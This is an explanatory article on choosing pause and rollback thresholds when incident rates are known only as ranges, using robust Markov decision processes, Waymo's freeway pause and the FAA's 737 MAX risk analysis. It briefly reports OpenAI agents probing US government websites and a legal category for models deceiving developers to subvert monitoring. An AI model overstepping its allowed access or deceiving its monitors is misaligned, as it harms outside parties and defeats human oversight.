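# Setting pause and rollback thresholds when incident rates are known only within ranges

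## What has to be decided, and what is not known?

A pause or rollback threshold is a limit, fixed in advance, on how often a system may cause harm before its operator stops it or returns to an earlier version. Operators must decide where to set this limit for vehicle fleets, vaccination programs, hospital procedures and software releases. They rarely know the actual rate of harm. Past incidents, sometimes combined with an engineering limit, only narrow it to a range. The mathematics for deciding with such a range comes from decision theory and applied probability. Its main model is the robust Markov decision process, which represents repeated decisions using sets of possible values instead of exact probabilities. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), date the field's active period from the mid-2000s.

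The robotaxi company Waymo had to decide twice in 2026 whether to pause freeway rides. In May, after trouble in freeway construction zones, it stopped them nationwide. They resumed from late July, after a six-week recall. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the company updated its software during the recall to handle closures and construction better. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, kept its cars on surface streets, and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

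At each review, the operator can leave the system running until the next review (continue), stop it with the option of restarting it (pause), or replace it with an earlier version or procedure (roll back). Which label applies depends a little on where one draws the boundary of the system. Waymo paused its freeway service, but to its California passengers this looked like a rollback to the service they had before November 2025, when the company first offered them freeway trips.

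What makes a pause worth having is that something changes while it lasts. OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026 after its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, and it said, as Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported, that it would resume only with additional safeguards in place. A pause without any such change just postpones the decision. It also teaches the operator nothing new about how often the running system fails, because a stopped system adds nothing to the record. (Testing with a specialist at the wheel is one way around this.)

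A threshold is the point at which the best choice switches from one of these actions to another. It can be a value of an estimated incident rate or of something the operator observes directly, such as a warning signal.

### Counting incidents

Here, an incident is a recorded harmful event or failure of the kind the operator wants to limit. The operator must decide which kinds to count, and the definitions in use for AI systems differ, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. The OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" both require harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public repository, also includes near harm. California's SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, even if no harm follows, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic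 risk. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many.

On November 5, three cars entered the Burlingame closure, and Waymo said that its recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. That day adds zero, one or three incidents to the record, depending on how an incident is defined. Later statistical analysis cannot fix this ambiguity, so the definition has to be settled before the analysis begins.

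Exposure is the amount of use over which the operator counts incidents, measured in units such as miles, doses, requests or review periods. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, or the chance of an incident per review period if reviews come at regular intervals. The two are nearly equal when incidents are rare.

An accurate rate can be irrelevant to a decision if it uses the wrong measure of exposure. Sataua reports that Waymo had driven more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026 and, by Waymo's own count, had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. That comparison averages over all kinds of road, but the trouble in November occurred largely in one setting. For the freeway decision, a more useful exposure would be something like the number of active closures the cars approached. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated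 vehicles at MIT, also noted that the software and the vehicles keep changing, so some of those miles were driven by a system that no longer exists.

### Chance and ignorance

Even if an operator knew that the chance of an incident was exactly 0.3% per period, the timing of the next incident would still be random. A hundred periods would pass without an incident about 74% of the time.

Suppose the operator knows only that the chance of an incident in each period is between 0.1% and 0.5%. The probability of a hundred clean periods is then about 90% at the low end and about 61% at the high end. Because a clean record is more likely than not at every rate in the range, the operator learns little from it about the true rate. This second kind of uncertainty is about the system itself, and it would remain even if the operator could average out all the luck.

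Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a car. If the car is pushed repeatedly with the same force, it reaches a slightly different speed each time, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If its mass is known only to be between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, and a better scale would help. A range of incident rates combines the two, because incidents happen by chance and their exact probability is unknown.

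Researchers disagree about whether ignorance should be expressed as a probability. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) traces the distinction between chance and ignorance to economists' contrast between roulette lotteries, whose odds can be established by experiment, and horse lotteries, whose odds express someone's beliefs. On this view, probabilities and Bayes' rule apply coherently to both. Badings and colleagues agree when likelihoods for the unknown quantity are available, but otherwise see no logical justification for treating a quantity such as a car's mass as random. Most methods in this field likewise assume that the operator has a range of incident rates and no defensible way to weight the rates within it. An operator who does have a defensible weighting loses information by ignoring it.

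Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, that expecting data to eventually shrink the range is an extra assumption. If road works come and go, the chance of an incident may vary between 0.1% and 0.5%, and no amount of driving will narrow it to a single value. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish a static case, in which the probabilities are drawn once and kept, from a resampled case, in which they are drawn again every period. The running example below treats the rates as fixed but unknown.

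Ranges also differ in how certain they are. If 950 to 1,050 kg is a tolerance the factory enforces on every car, the range is certain. Modelers get similar ranges when they merge many detailed states into one coarse state and keep the bounds wide enough to cover all of them, a technique Suilen and colleagues call abstraction. These bounds are as reliable as the detailed model they come from.

A range estimated from an incident record holds only with a stated confidence. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the true probabilities lie inside their ranges with probability at least one minus an error that the user chooses. The confidence describes how reliable the method is, so a 95% method may miss the true rate one time in twenty, and the operator can't tell from a finished range whether it is one of the misses. The chances of a miss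 add up across ranges, so four ranges at 95% each guarantee only an 80% chance that all four are right. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) therefore divides the total allowed error equally among the ranges before computing any of them. Any bound the operator derives from the ranges carries the same chance of being wrong.

### The decision as a Markov decision process

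A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model therefore treats a warning that has lasted for ten reviews the same as one that began today, unless the modeler includes the warning's age in the state.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. It may also use the whole history or choose actions at random. Policies are usually compared by the expected total of discounted future rewards, called the value of the state from which the system starts. The discount factor, written γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies each reward once for every period of delay. Grand-Clément points out an older interpretation that suits deployments well, in which 1 − γ is the chance per period of leaving the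 system and earning nothing afterwards. A discount factor of 0.9 then describes an operator who expects a 10% chance each period that the system will end for some unrelated reason.

The values under the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward this period from action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. A state's value is the expected reward from the best action now, plus the discounted average value of the states that action leads to. The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation. Value iteration finds them by putting any guess into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. Each round cuts the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Grand-Clément proves that it is enough to consider policies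 that depend only on the current state and never randomize, provided that there are finitely many states and actions and the probabilities are known.

The operator does not meet that proviso, but can write down every transition model it regards as possible. This collection is the uncertainty set. The most common version is an interval MDP, which gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. The bounds must allow at least one proper distribution. To ensure this, *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) requires that, for each state and action, the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every lower bound equals its upper bound.

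Because probabilities must sum to 1, the ranges can restrict each other. In an example from Badings and colleagues, one transition has a range of 0.5 to 0.8 and the only alternative has a range of 0.2 to 0.4. The first transition's probability must be at least 0.6, not 0.5, because the second's can't exceed 0.4.

### The running example

One small interval MDP can illustrate most of what follows. The system is in either a normal or a warning state, and the operator can see which. The percentages are the chances per period if the operator continues, with midpoints in brackets.

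| | From normal | From warning |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from continuing | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of an incident | 0.1–0.5% (0.3%) | 0.5–2.5% (1.5%) |
| Chance of moving to the other state | 5–15% (10%) | 20–40% (30%) |
| Chance of staying put (the remainder) | 84.5–94.9% (89.7%) | 57.5–79.5% (68.5%) |
| Cost of an incident, which also ends the deployment | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Value of rolling back | 0 | 0 |

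The discount factor is 0.9, so a system that earned 10 every period and never had an incident would be worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. One incident causes a loss of 1,000, ten times that amount.

The obvious first step is to take the midpoints as if they were the truth. In normal, a period of continuing brings 10 and costs 0.003 × 1,000 = 3 in expected harm, so the expected reward is 7. In warning the expected harm is 15 and the expected reward is −5. If the operator continues in both states, the Bellman equation becomes two linear equations:

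$$V_{\text{normal}}=7+0.9\,(0.897\,V_{\text{normal}}+0.100\,V_{\text{warning}})$$

$$V_{\text{warning}}=-5+0.9\,(0.300\,V_{\text{normal}}+0.685\,V_{\text{warning}})$$

The solution gives a value of about 45 in normal and 19 in warning. Rolling back has a value of 0, so the best policy at the midpoints, called the nominal policy, is to always continue. Rolling back on every warning would lower the value to about 36 in normal and 0 in warning.

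The operator expects to lose 5 in every period spent in the warning state, but continuing can still be the better choice because each period brings a 30% chance of returning to normal, where the system earns money again. Value iteration favors rollback in warning when four or fewer periods remain, and continuing when five or more remain. The nominal policy therefore depends on the system running long enough to recover the expected losses.

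The table has no row for pausing because, in this model, a pause adds value only through the repair made during it. A one-period pause that earned nothing and left the system in warning would be worth 0.9 × 19, or about 17, which is less than continuing immediately. A single pause that reliably returned the system to normal would be worth about 41 before subtracting the cost of the repair.

The calculations so far assume a 1.5% chance of an incident in the warning state, but the operator knows only that the chance lies between 0.5% and 2.5%. Across that range, the expected reward for a period in warning falls from +5 to −15. The break-even rate, at which continuing and rolling back are worth the same, is just under 2% in the warning state when every other probability is at its midpoint. An operator should therefore continue if the true rate is 1.8% but roll back at the first warning if it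 is 2.2%, and could be looking at the same table in either case.

Other numbers besides the incident rate are also uncertain. The chance of recovering from a warning may be 20% instead of 30%, and warnings may be more frequent than the midpoint estimate. Suilen and colleagues note that such errors can accumulate along a path through the model, so several modest errors may produce a large difference in value. Grand-Clément notes more generally that a policy that does well at the point estimates may do badly at other probabilities, even close ones. The nominal policy is the best one for a single model out of the infinitely many that the table allows, and the operator does not know which model is true, so it is unclear whether the operator can trust that policy.

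## Which rule should set the threshold when the rate is only a range?

The effect of a decision rule is easiest to see if the running example has only one state, with a chance $p$ of an incident in each period. The other numbers stay the same: earnings are 10, an incident loses 1,000 and ends the deployment, rollback is worth 0, and γ is 0.9.

### The break-even rate

For an operator who always continues, the Bellman equation has a single unknown:

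$$V=10-1000\,p+\gamma(1-p)\,V\qquad\text{so}\qquad V(p)=\frac{10-1000\,p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

The denominator is positive for every γ below 1, so whether continuing is worth more or less than 0 depends only on the numerator. The numerator is zero at $p$ = 10/1,000 = 1%, so the break-even rate is the benefit of one period divided by the loss from one incident. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing is worth much more at a rate of 0.2% (668 instead of 79), but the operator still switches at 1%.

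The units do not matter either, because, as Grand-Clément notes, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The operator needs only a ratio, such as "an incident does a hundred times as much harm as a good period does good", and people can often agree on a ratio without agreeing on a price for harm.

This simple formula holds only if continuing offers no chance of reaching a better state and rollback is worth nothing. In the two-state model, the break-even rate in the warning state was just under 2% because continuing could also return the system to normal. If the earlier version earned 4 per period and never had an incident, rolling back to it would be worth 40. The new version's break-even rate would then fall to about 0.58% and depend on the discount factor.

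Suppose the operator knows only that the rate lies between 0.2% and 1.6%. Continuing is worth about +79 at the low end and −52 at the high end. At the midpoint, 0.9%, it is worth about +9, so the nominal policy is to continue. The rules below all treat this as a one-time choice; repeated decisions need the algorithm in the next section.

### Seven ways to choose

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s to judge each action by its worst result and to take the action whose worst result is best. This rule is called maximin. Continuing could be worth as little as −52 and rollback is worth 0, so the operator rolls back. Robust MDPs apply the same rule to whole policies. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, describe an operator who picks a policy π and an adversary who then picks the transition probabilities $P$ from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$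 to make the expected total reward $R$ as small as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P)$$

Maximin guarantees that the expected value is at least the number computed if the true rate is anywhere in the range, and nobody has to say which rates are likelier. Its drawback is that only the worst end of the range affects the choice. If continuing at 0.2% were worth 79,000 instead of 79, the operator would still roll back. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that, for the uncertainty sets they study, some robust policy is also the ordinary best policy for one model in the set. In this example that model has a rate of 1.6%, so an operator who uses maximin makes the same choice as one who is certain the rate is 1.6%.

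In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested comparing regrets. The regret of an action at a given rate is the value of the best action at that rate minus the value of the action taken. Minimax regret selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. Continuing has a largest regret of 52, which occurs if the rate is 1.6% and the operator should have rolled back. Rolling back has a largest regret of 79, which occurs if the rate is 0.2%, so under this rule the operator continues.

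The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in medicine and public policy, where planners often know only bounds on a treatment's effects. He reasons that withholding a good treatment is also an error, which maximin can leave out. Manski also showed that splitting a population between two treatments often reduces the maximum regret. If the operator continued with probability 60%, the largest regret would fall from 52 to about 31. Grand-Clément warns that randomized policies are hard to explain to practitioners because they leave part of the decision to a random number generator. Running the new version on 60% of a fleet has roughly the same effect on regret and is easier to defend.

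A well-known objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose an insurer offers the operator a contract that adds 40 to the payoff from rollback if the rate is 1.6% and subtracts 30 if it is 0.2%. The largest regret from continuing rises to 92, because the contract is the best option at 1.6%. The largest regret is still 79 for rollback alone and is 109 for rollback with the contract. The operator therefore switches from continuing to rolling back, even though it declines the contract.

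In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which became the standard case for Bayesian decisions, Savage showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency axioms acts as if they assigned probabilities to the possible rates and chose the action with the highest average value. These probabilities are called a prior. A prior that gives equal weight to every rate between 0.2% and 1.6% makes continuing worth about +11, while one that gives equal weight to every doubling of the rate makes it worth +32, though either could be described as having no opinion about the rate. With 70% of the weight on 1.6% and the rest on 0.2%, continuing is worth −13, so the operator rolls back. The Bayesian rule uses everything the operator knows, but it also requires probabilities that the operator may have no grounds for choosing.

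Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler offered a middle position in 1989. Their decision maker has a set of priors, computes the average value of each action under every prior in the set, and picks the action whose lowest average is highest. Suppose the operator believes the rate is either 0.2% or 1.6%, with a 30% to 50% chance that it is the higher one. The average value of continuing then lies between +13 and +39, so the operator continues. If the chance could be as high as 70%, the lowest average is −13 and the operator rolls back. If the set contains every possible prior, this rule gives the same result as Wald's. The approach uses partial knowledge that maximin discards, but the limits of a set of priors can be even harder to justify than the limits of a range.

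Peter Walley, in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), also used sets of priors but allowed the answer to be "undecided". Under his rule, the operator rejects an action only if some other action has a higher average under every prior in the set. With the full range from 0.2% to 1.6%, the operator can reject neither continuing nor rolling back. That result describes the evidence accurately, but the operator must still either leave the system on or turn it off, and so needs a separate rule for undecided cases.

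In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each action as α times its worst value over the range plus (1 − α) times its best, where α measures pessimism. At α = 1 this rule is maximin. In the example, the operator continues as long as α is below 60%. When there are two actions and one is certain to be worth 0, an α of one half always gives the same choice as minimax regret. An organization can fix α in advance and apply it to every system, which makes its caution visible and consistent. But no evidence can show that one α is right. The score also doesn't depend on how likely engineers think the upper end of the range is.

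Percentile criteria drop the most extreme cases. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor brought them to MDPs in 2010. The operator looks for a policy and a value $y$, as high as possible, such that the policy is worth at least $y$ with a chosen probability:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Pr\big(R(\pi,P)\ge y\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

This rule also needs a prior, because its probability is over the unknown model. With equal weight on every rate and ε = 10%, continuing is worth at least −41 with 90% probability, and the operator rolls back. In this one-off choice, the operator continues only if the rate has at least a 90% probability of being below 1%, and under this prior that probability is 57%. Many organizations already describe their risk tolerance this way, but the size of the losses in the remaining 10% doesn't affect the choice. Delage and Mannor also found that some versions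 of the problem are easy to compute and others are intractable.

The table compares the rules that give a definite answer from the range, two of which also use a prior. The last column gives the highest upper end at which the operator would still continue, with the lower end held at 0.2%.

| Rule | Result of continuing, range 0.2–1.6% | Choice | Highest upper end for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
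| Maximin | −52 | Roll back | 1.0% |
| Percentile, 90%, equal weights | −41 | Roll back | 1.1% |
| Hurwicz, α = 75% | −20 | Roll back | 1.3% |
| Midpoint only | +9 | Continue | 1.8% |
| Bayesian, equal weights | +11 | Continue | 1.8% |
| Minimax regret | Regret of 52, against 79 for rollback | Continue | 1.9% |

Changing the rule moves the threshold by a factor of about two, while the incident rate is uncertain by a factor of eight, so an operator with limited time may gain more from checking the upper end of the range than from debating the rule. The operator still has to choose a rule, however. The mathematician John Milnor compared several of these rules in 1954 and showed that none could satisfy all of a list of reasonable requirements.

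### Does maximin forbid every new system?

The economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin in 1975 with an example. Someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, this person should stay in New York and, by the same reasoning, never cross a street.

Harsanyi's example applies maximin to outcomes, whereas a robust MDP applies it to incident *rates* and averages over the possible outcomes at the worst rate. If the chance of a crash is at most one in several million flights, maximin over rates allows the flight, because even the upper end of the range is far below the break-even rate. The same rule allows any system whose upper end is below the break-even rate, however terrible a single incident would be.

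The charge is more serious when a system has no record. If the operator allows for every rate from 0 to 100%, continuing could be worth −990, so maximin never lets the system start. No record then builds up, and the range never narrows. A defender of maximin can answer that the rule takes the range as given, and that the operator should leave out rates that tests, engineering limits or experience with similar systems already exclude. This is fair, but the dispute then becomes which rates belong in the range, and both supporters and opponents of the launch have a reason to set its upper end to get the decision they want.

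Lowering the stakes also helps. Suppose a trial version runs under supervision, so that it earns only 4 per period but an incident costs only 100. Its break-even rate is 4%, and even at 1.6% it is worth about +21. An operator using maximin would therefore reject the full deployment and accept the supervised trial. The operator would still need some evidence that the trial's incident rate is below 4%, so maximin rules out new systems about which nobody knows anything.

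The result also depends on the risks of rolling back. So far rollback has been worth exactly 0, which is unrealistic for a hospital that must use one procedure or another. Suppose the old procedure yields 4 per period and has an incident rate of exactly 1.2%. It is worth −72, and the new procedure is worth −52 at worst, so maximin favors the new one. Similarly, people who go without a vaccine remain exposed to the disease. An operator who applies the worst case to the new option but treats the familiar one as safe adds a bias toward the status quo that Wald's rule doesn't require.

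### The 737 MAX calculation

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. On November 7, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond. FAA engineers finished a numerical risk analysis on December 3.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the analysis assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed MCAS, even with the directive in force. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the exact figure as 15.4. The guideline was 0.02, and the FAA must at least issue a directive when a result exceeds it. The agency's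 review form, published by the House Transportation Committee (2020), puts the expected deaths at 2,920.9.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, and the agency grounded the model three days later. FlightGlobal reported that the two crashes killed 346 people.

The result of 15.4, against a limit of 0.02, is a forecast for the whole life of a fleet that never gets a fix. The FAA expected a fix, so the result is a weaker case for grounding than it looks. Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator in 2019, said the analysis was meant to help determine how quickly the agency should require the fix, according to FlightGlobal. An agency spokesperson quoted in The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes* (2019) said it had been clear from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed. Using a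 range for the share of pilots who fail would not have changed that finding. If the predicted number of crashes is proportional to that share, the share would have to be about one in 77,000 to meet the limit.

The harder decision was whether to keep flying until the fix arrived. The House Transportation Committee reports that the FAA expected the fix by July 2019. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) gives the planned date as April 12.

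We can roughly estimate the risk in between from the published figures. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft in the five months between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. At that pace, an average of about 375 aircraft would have flown during the seven months to July, for a total of about 220 aircraft-years. If the lifetime forecast is spread evenly over all aircraft-years, that gives 0.02 to 0.05 expected crashes. The lower figure assumes that each aircraft flies for 30 years, and the higher one that the fleet builds up and shrinks again within 30 years. A fix in April would roughly halve both figures.

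Whether that justifies grounding again depends on how bad a crash is relative to grounding. Suppose a crash is ten times as bad as grounding the fleet until July. Break-even is then 0.1 expected crashes, and flying is better at the point estimate. Grounding becomes better if between 2 and 4 pilots in 100 fail to react, instead of 1. If a crash is a hundred times as bad as the grounding, the fleet should stop flying even at the FAA's estimate.

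So much depended on the figure of 1 in 100, which had little support. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian about a different analysis in which he had to estimate how often pilots would respond wrongly to a failure. The pilots he asked gave widely different answers. He settled on 1 in 100, but another choice could have changed the result significantly. In the MAX's case, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, compared with the four seconds that FAA guidance assumes, and called the result catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

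The FAA knew about two real flights. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. One failure in two attempts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 98.7%, which excludes 1%. This is weak evidence, because neither crew had seen the directive and the FAA was looking at these flights only because one of them had crashed. Still, it makes a true failure rate of 10% or more hard to rule out.

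If the range runs from 1% to 50% and a crash is again ten times as bad as the grounding, at least 1.2 crashes would be expected before July at the top of the range. Maximin requires grounding the fleet. So does minimax regret, because flying could turn out worse than grounding by about 11 times the loss from grounding, while an unnecessary grounding would add at most one such loss. A Bayesian choosing between the two ends would ground the fleet if the 50% figure had more than about a 7% chance of being right. The rules disagreed in the running example, but here they agree because the point estimate was at the bottom of a range that extended very far above it.

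Someone who trusted the directive could have chosen a much narrower range, perhaps 0.5% to 2%, and on the lower exposure estimate every rule would have let the flights continue. This is close to the defense the FAA gave. Aerospace America reported that Dickson told Congress the agency had believed the directive would suffice, and the spokesperson quoted by The Hill said such analyses tend to overstate risk. Later events make that defense harder to accept. On the December figures, the chance of another crash by March 10 was only about 1 to 2%. After that crash, engineers suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days if the aircraft were not fixed, according to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*. That is roughly 20 to 40 times the December rate. FAA officials set the estimate aside because managers had not reviewed it and it lacked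 detailed flight data.

Congress later ordered an outside review of the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's guidance for these decisions considered only point estimates. Engineers sometimes tested one input at a time but did not calculate the combined effect of all the uncertain inputs. The panel recommended a written protocol for using ranges. If the whole range lies on one side of the guideline, the decision is clear. If the range crosses the guideline, the agency can collect more data or give more weight to other safety principles, such as having a backup for every critical function. Giving more weight to those principles would have counted against letting the MAX keep flying, because MCAS relied on a single sensor and its backup was the pilot, whose reliability was the uncertain number.

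## How does interval value iteration find the worst and the best case?

When a single incident rate is the only unknown, the worst case is the upper end of its range. A model with several states has many unknown probabilities, and it is not always obvious which end of each range is worse. The probabilities must also sum to 1, so they can't always all take their worst values together. Interval value iteration finds the worst combination that the ranges allow and, in the same run, the best policy against it. With one change, it finds the best combination instead.

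### A game against an imaginary opponent

Under maximin, the operator plays against an opponent, which much of the literature calls nature, and the game can proceed period by period. In each period, the operator sees the state and picks an action. The opponent then picks the probabilities of the next states within the ranges for that state and action, and the next state is drawn at random from those probabilities.

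If the operator continues in the warning state, for example, the opponent may set the chance of an incident to 2.5% but not to 3%, and cannot control whether an incident then happens. The opponent is hypothetical and is used only to compute the maximin guarantee.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the value of this game satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation:

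$$\underline V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\underline V(s')\,\big]$$

Here $\underline V(s)$ is the worst-case value of state $s$, and $a$ is the operator's action. $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions over next states that are consistent with the ranges for that state and action. The opponent picks $p$ from this set, and $p(s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$ is $r(s,a,s')$, and γ is the discount factor.

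The ordinary Bellman equation uses a single distribution, so it has no minimum over distributions and can keep the expected reward outside the sum. Here the reward has to go inside the sum, because the opponent also controls how often the operator incurs the penalty for an incident.

For the best case, the minimum becomes a maximum:

$$\overline V(s)=\max_{a}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\overline V(s')\,\big]$$

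The opponent has turned into a partner who picks the most favorable probabilities.

The equation lets the opponent choose new probabilities every period, whereas the running example treats the rates as fixed. This makes no difference for a policy that looks only at the current state. Iyengar showed that the opponent's best reply to such a policy is to pick the same probabilities every period.

### The sorting step

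To use the equation, one has to solve the inner minimum for every state and action. With ranges this is a small linear program, and it has a shortcut:

1. Work out what each next state is worth: the reward for reaching it plus γ times its current value.
2. Sort the next states from worst to best.
3. Give each next state its lower bound, and add up how much probability is left over.
4. Go down the list from the worst state and raise each probability to its upper bound until the leftover runs out. The state where it runs out gets whatever remains, and all better states keep their lower bounds.

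The table shows these steps for continuing in the warning state, using the final worst-case values of 20.9 for normal and 0 for warning. The earnings of 10 are the same whatever happens, so they can be added at the end.

| Next state, worst first | Worth | Range | Lower bound | Added | Opponent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | −1,000 | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Warning | 0 | 57.5–79.5% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 77.5% |
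| Normal | 18.8 | 20–40% | 20.0% | 0 | 20.0% |

The lower bounds sum to 78%, which leaves 22% to assign. Adding 2 points to incidents brings them to their upper bound. The remaining 20 points go to staying in warning, which is then 2 points below its upper bound.

The opponent can't lower the average any further than this. If a distribution leaves a worse state below its upper bound and a better state above its lower bound, the opponent can lower the average by moving a little probability from the better state to the worse one. For instance, moving one percentage point from normal to warning lowers it by about 0.19. The average reaches its minimum only when no such move is left, which is when the sorting step stops.

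The result can also be written as a formula. Number the next states from worst to best, and let $w_i$ be the worth of state $i$, $l_i$ and $u_i$ its lower and upper bounds, and $k$ the state where the leftover runs out. The minimum is then

$$w_k+\sum_{i<k}u_i\,(w_i-w_k)+\sum_{i>k}l_i\,(w_i-w_k)$$

*A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) gives an equivalent expression. In the table, $k$ is the warning state, so the minimum is 0.025 × (−1,000) + 0.2 × 18.8, or about −21.2. Adding the earnings of 10 gives −11.2 for continuing in the warning state.

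The best case uses the same steps with the list in reverse order. The first 20 points then go to normal, raising it to 40%. The last 2 go to staying in warning, and incidents remain at 0.5%.

Sorting $n$ next states takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations, and assigning the probability takes one pass through the sorted list. An ordinary Bellman update already needs about $n$ operations to compute the average, so this method adds only a logarithmic factor. If the rewards do not depend on the next state, the order is the same for every state and action, so one sort per round is enough.

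Sorting is needed because the bad end of a range can depend on the states' values. In the running example the order is obvious, since incidents are bad and warning is worse than normal. But if every warning led to a free overhaul that left the system worth 50, normal would be worth slightly less than warning, about 48 in the worst case. The opponent would then make warnings as rare as possible, at 5% instead of 15%.

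### Repeating the step

The right order of the states depends on their values, which themselves depend on the order. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997) handle this with interval value iteration, described in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*. The algorithm sorts the states by the current estimates of their values, uses that order to pick the worst probabilities, and does one round of ordinary value iteration with them. It then repeats these steps with the new values.

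The first round of the running example starts with all values at zero. In the normal state, the lower bounds sum to 89.6%, which leaves 10.4 percentage points to assign. Adding 0.4 to incidents and 10 to warnings brings both to their upper bounds, so continuing is worth 10 − 5 = 5. In the warning state, the incident chance rises to 2.5%, and continuing is worth 10 − 25 = −15. Rolling back is worth 0, so the operator rolls back, and the value of the warning state stays at 0.

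In the second round, normal is worth 5 + 0.9 × 0.845 × 5, or about 8.8. The table follows both cases from there.

| Round | Worst case: normal | Worst case: continuing in warning | Best case: normal | Best case: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | −15.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.8 | −14.1 | 16.9 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 11.7 | −13.4 | 23.9 | 16.9 |
| 10 | 19.5 | −11.6 | 56.4 | 48.2 |
| Limit | 20.9 | −11.2 | 85.4 | 77.0 |

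In the worst case, the value of continuing in the warning state never rises above zero. The robust policy is therefore to continue in the normal state and roll back in the warning state, while the nominal policy, computed from the midpoints of the ranges, was to continue in both.

The worst-case value comes within 0.1 of its limit after 20 rounds, while the best-case value takes 64. In the worst case, there is a 15.5% chance in every period that an incident or a rollback ends the deployment, so rewards far in the future hardly affect the result. In the best case, the system nearly always keeps running, so only the discount factor limits how many future periods matter.

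A bad starting guess does not change the limits that the values approach. If the worst-case run starts with 0 for normal and 100 for warning, the first two rounds rank the two states in the wrong order, so the opponent picks the wrong probabilities. By the end of the second round, the values are 14.7 for normal and 7.4 for warning, so the third round ranks them correctly.

Robust policy iteration evaluates a complete policy in the worst case, improves it wherever another action looks better, and repeats until nothing changes. The nominal policy has worst-case values of −10.6 and −55.9, so rolling back looks better in both states. Rolling back everywhere is worth 0 in each state. Continuing then looks better in normal (5 against 0) but not in warning (−15 against 0), so after three evaluations the algorithm settles on the robust policy of continuing in normal and rolling back in warning. Suilen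 and colleagues write that robust policy iteration seems to be the preferred method because it solves fewer inner problems, though they knew of no extensive comparison that confirmed this.

### Which decisions depend on the ranges?

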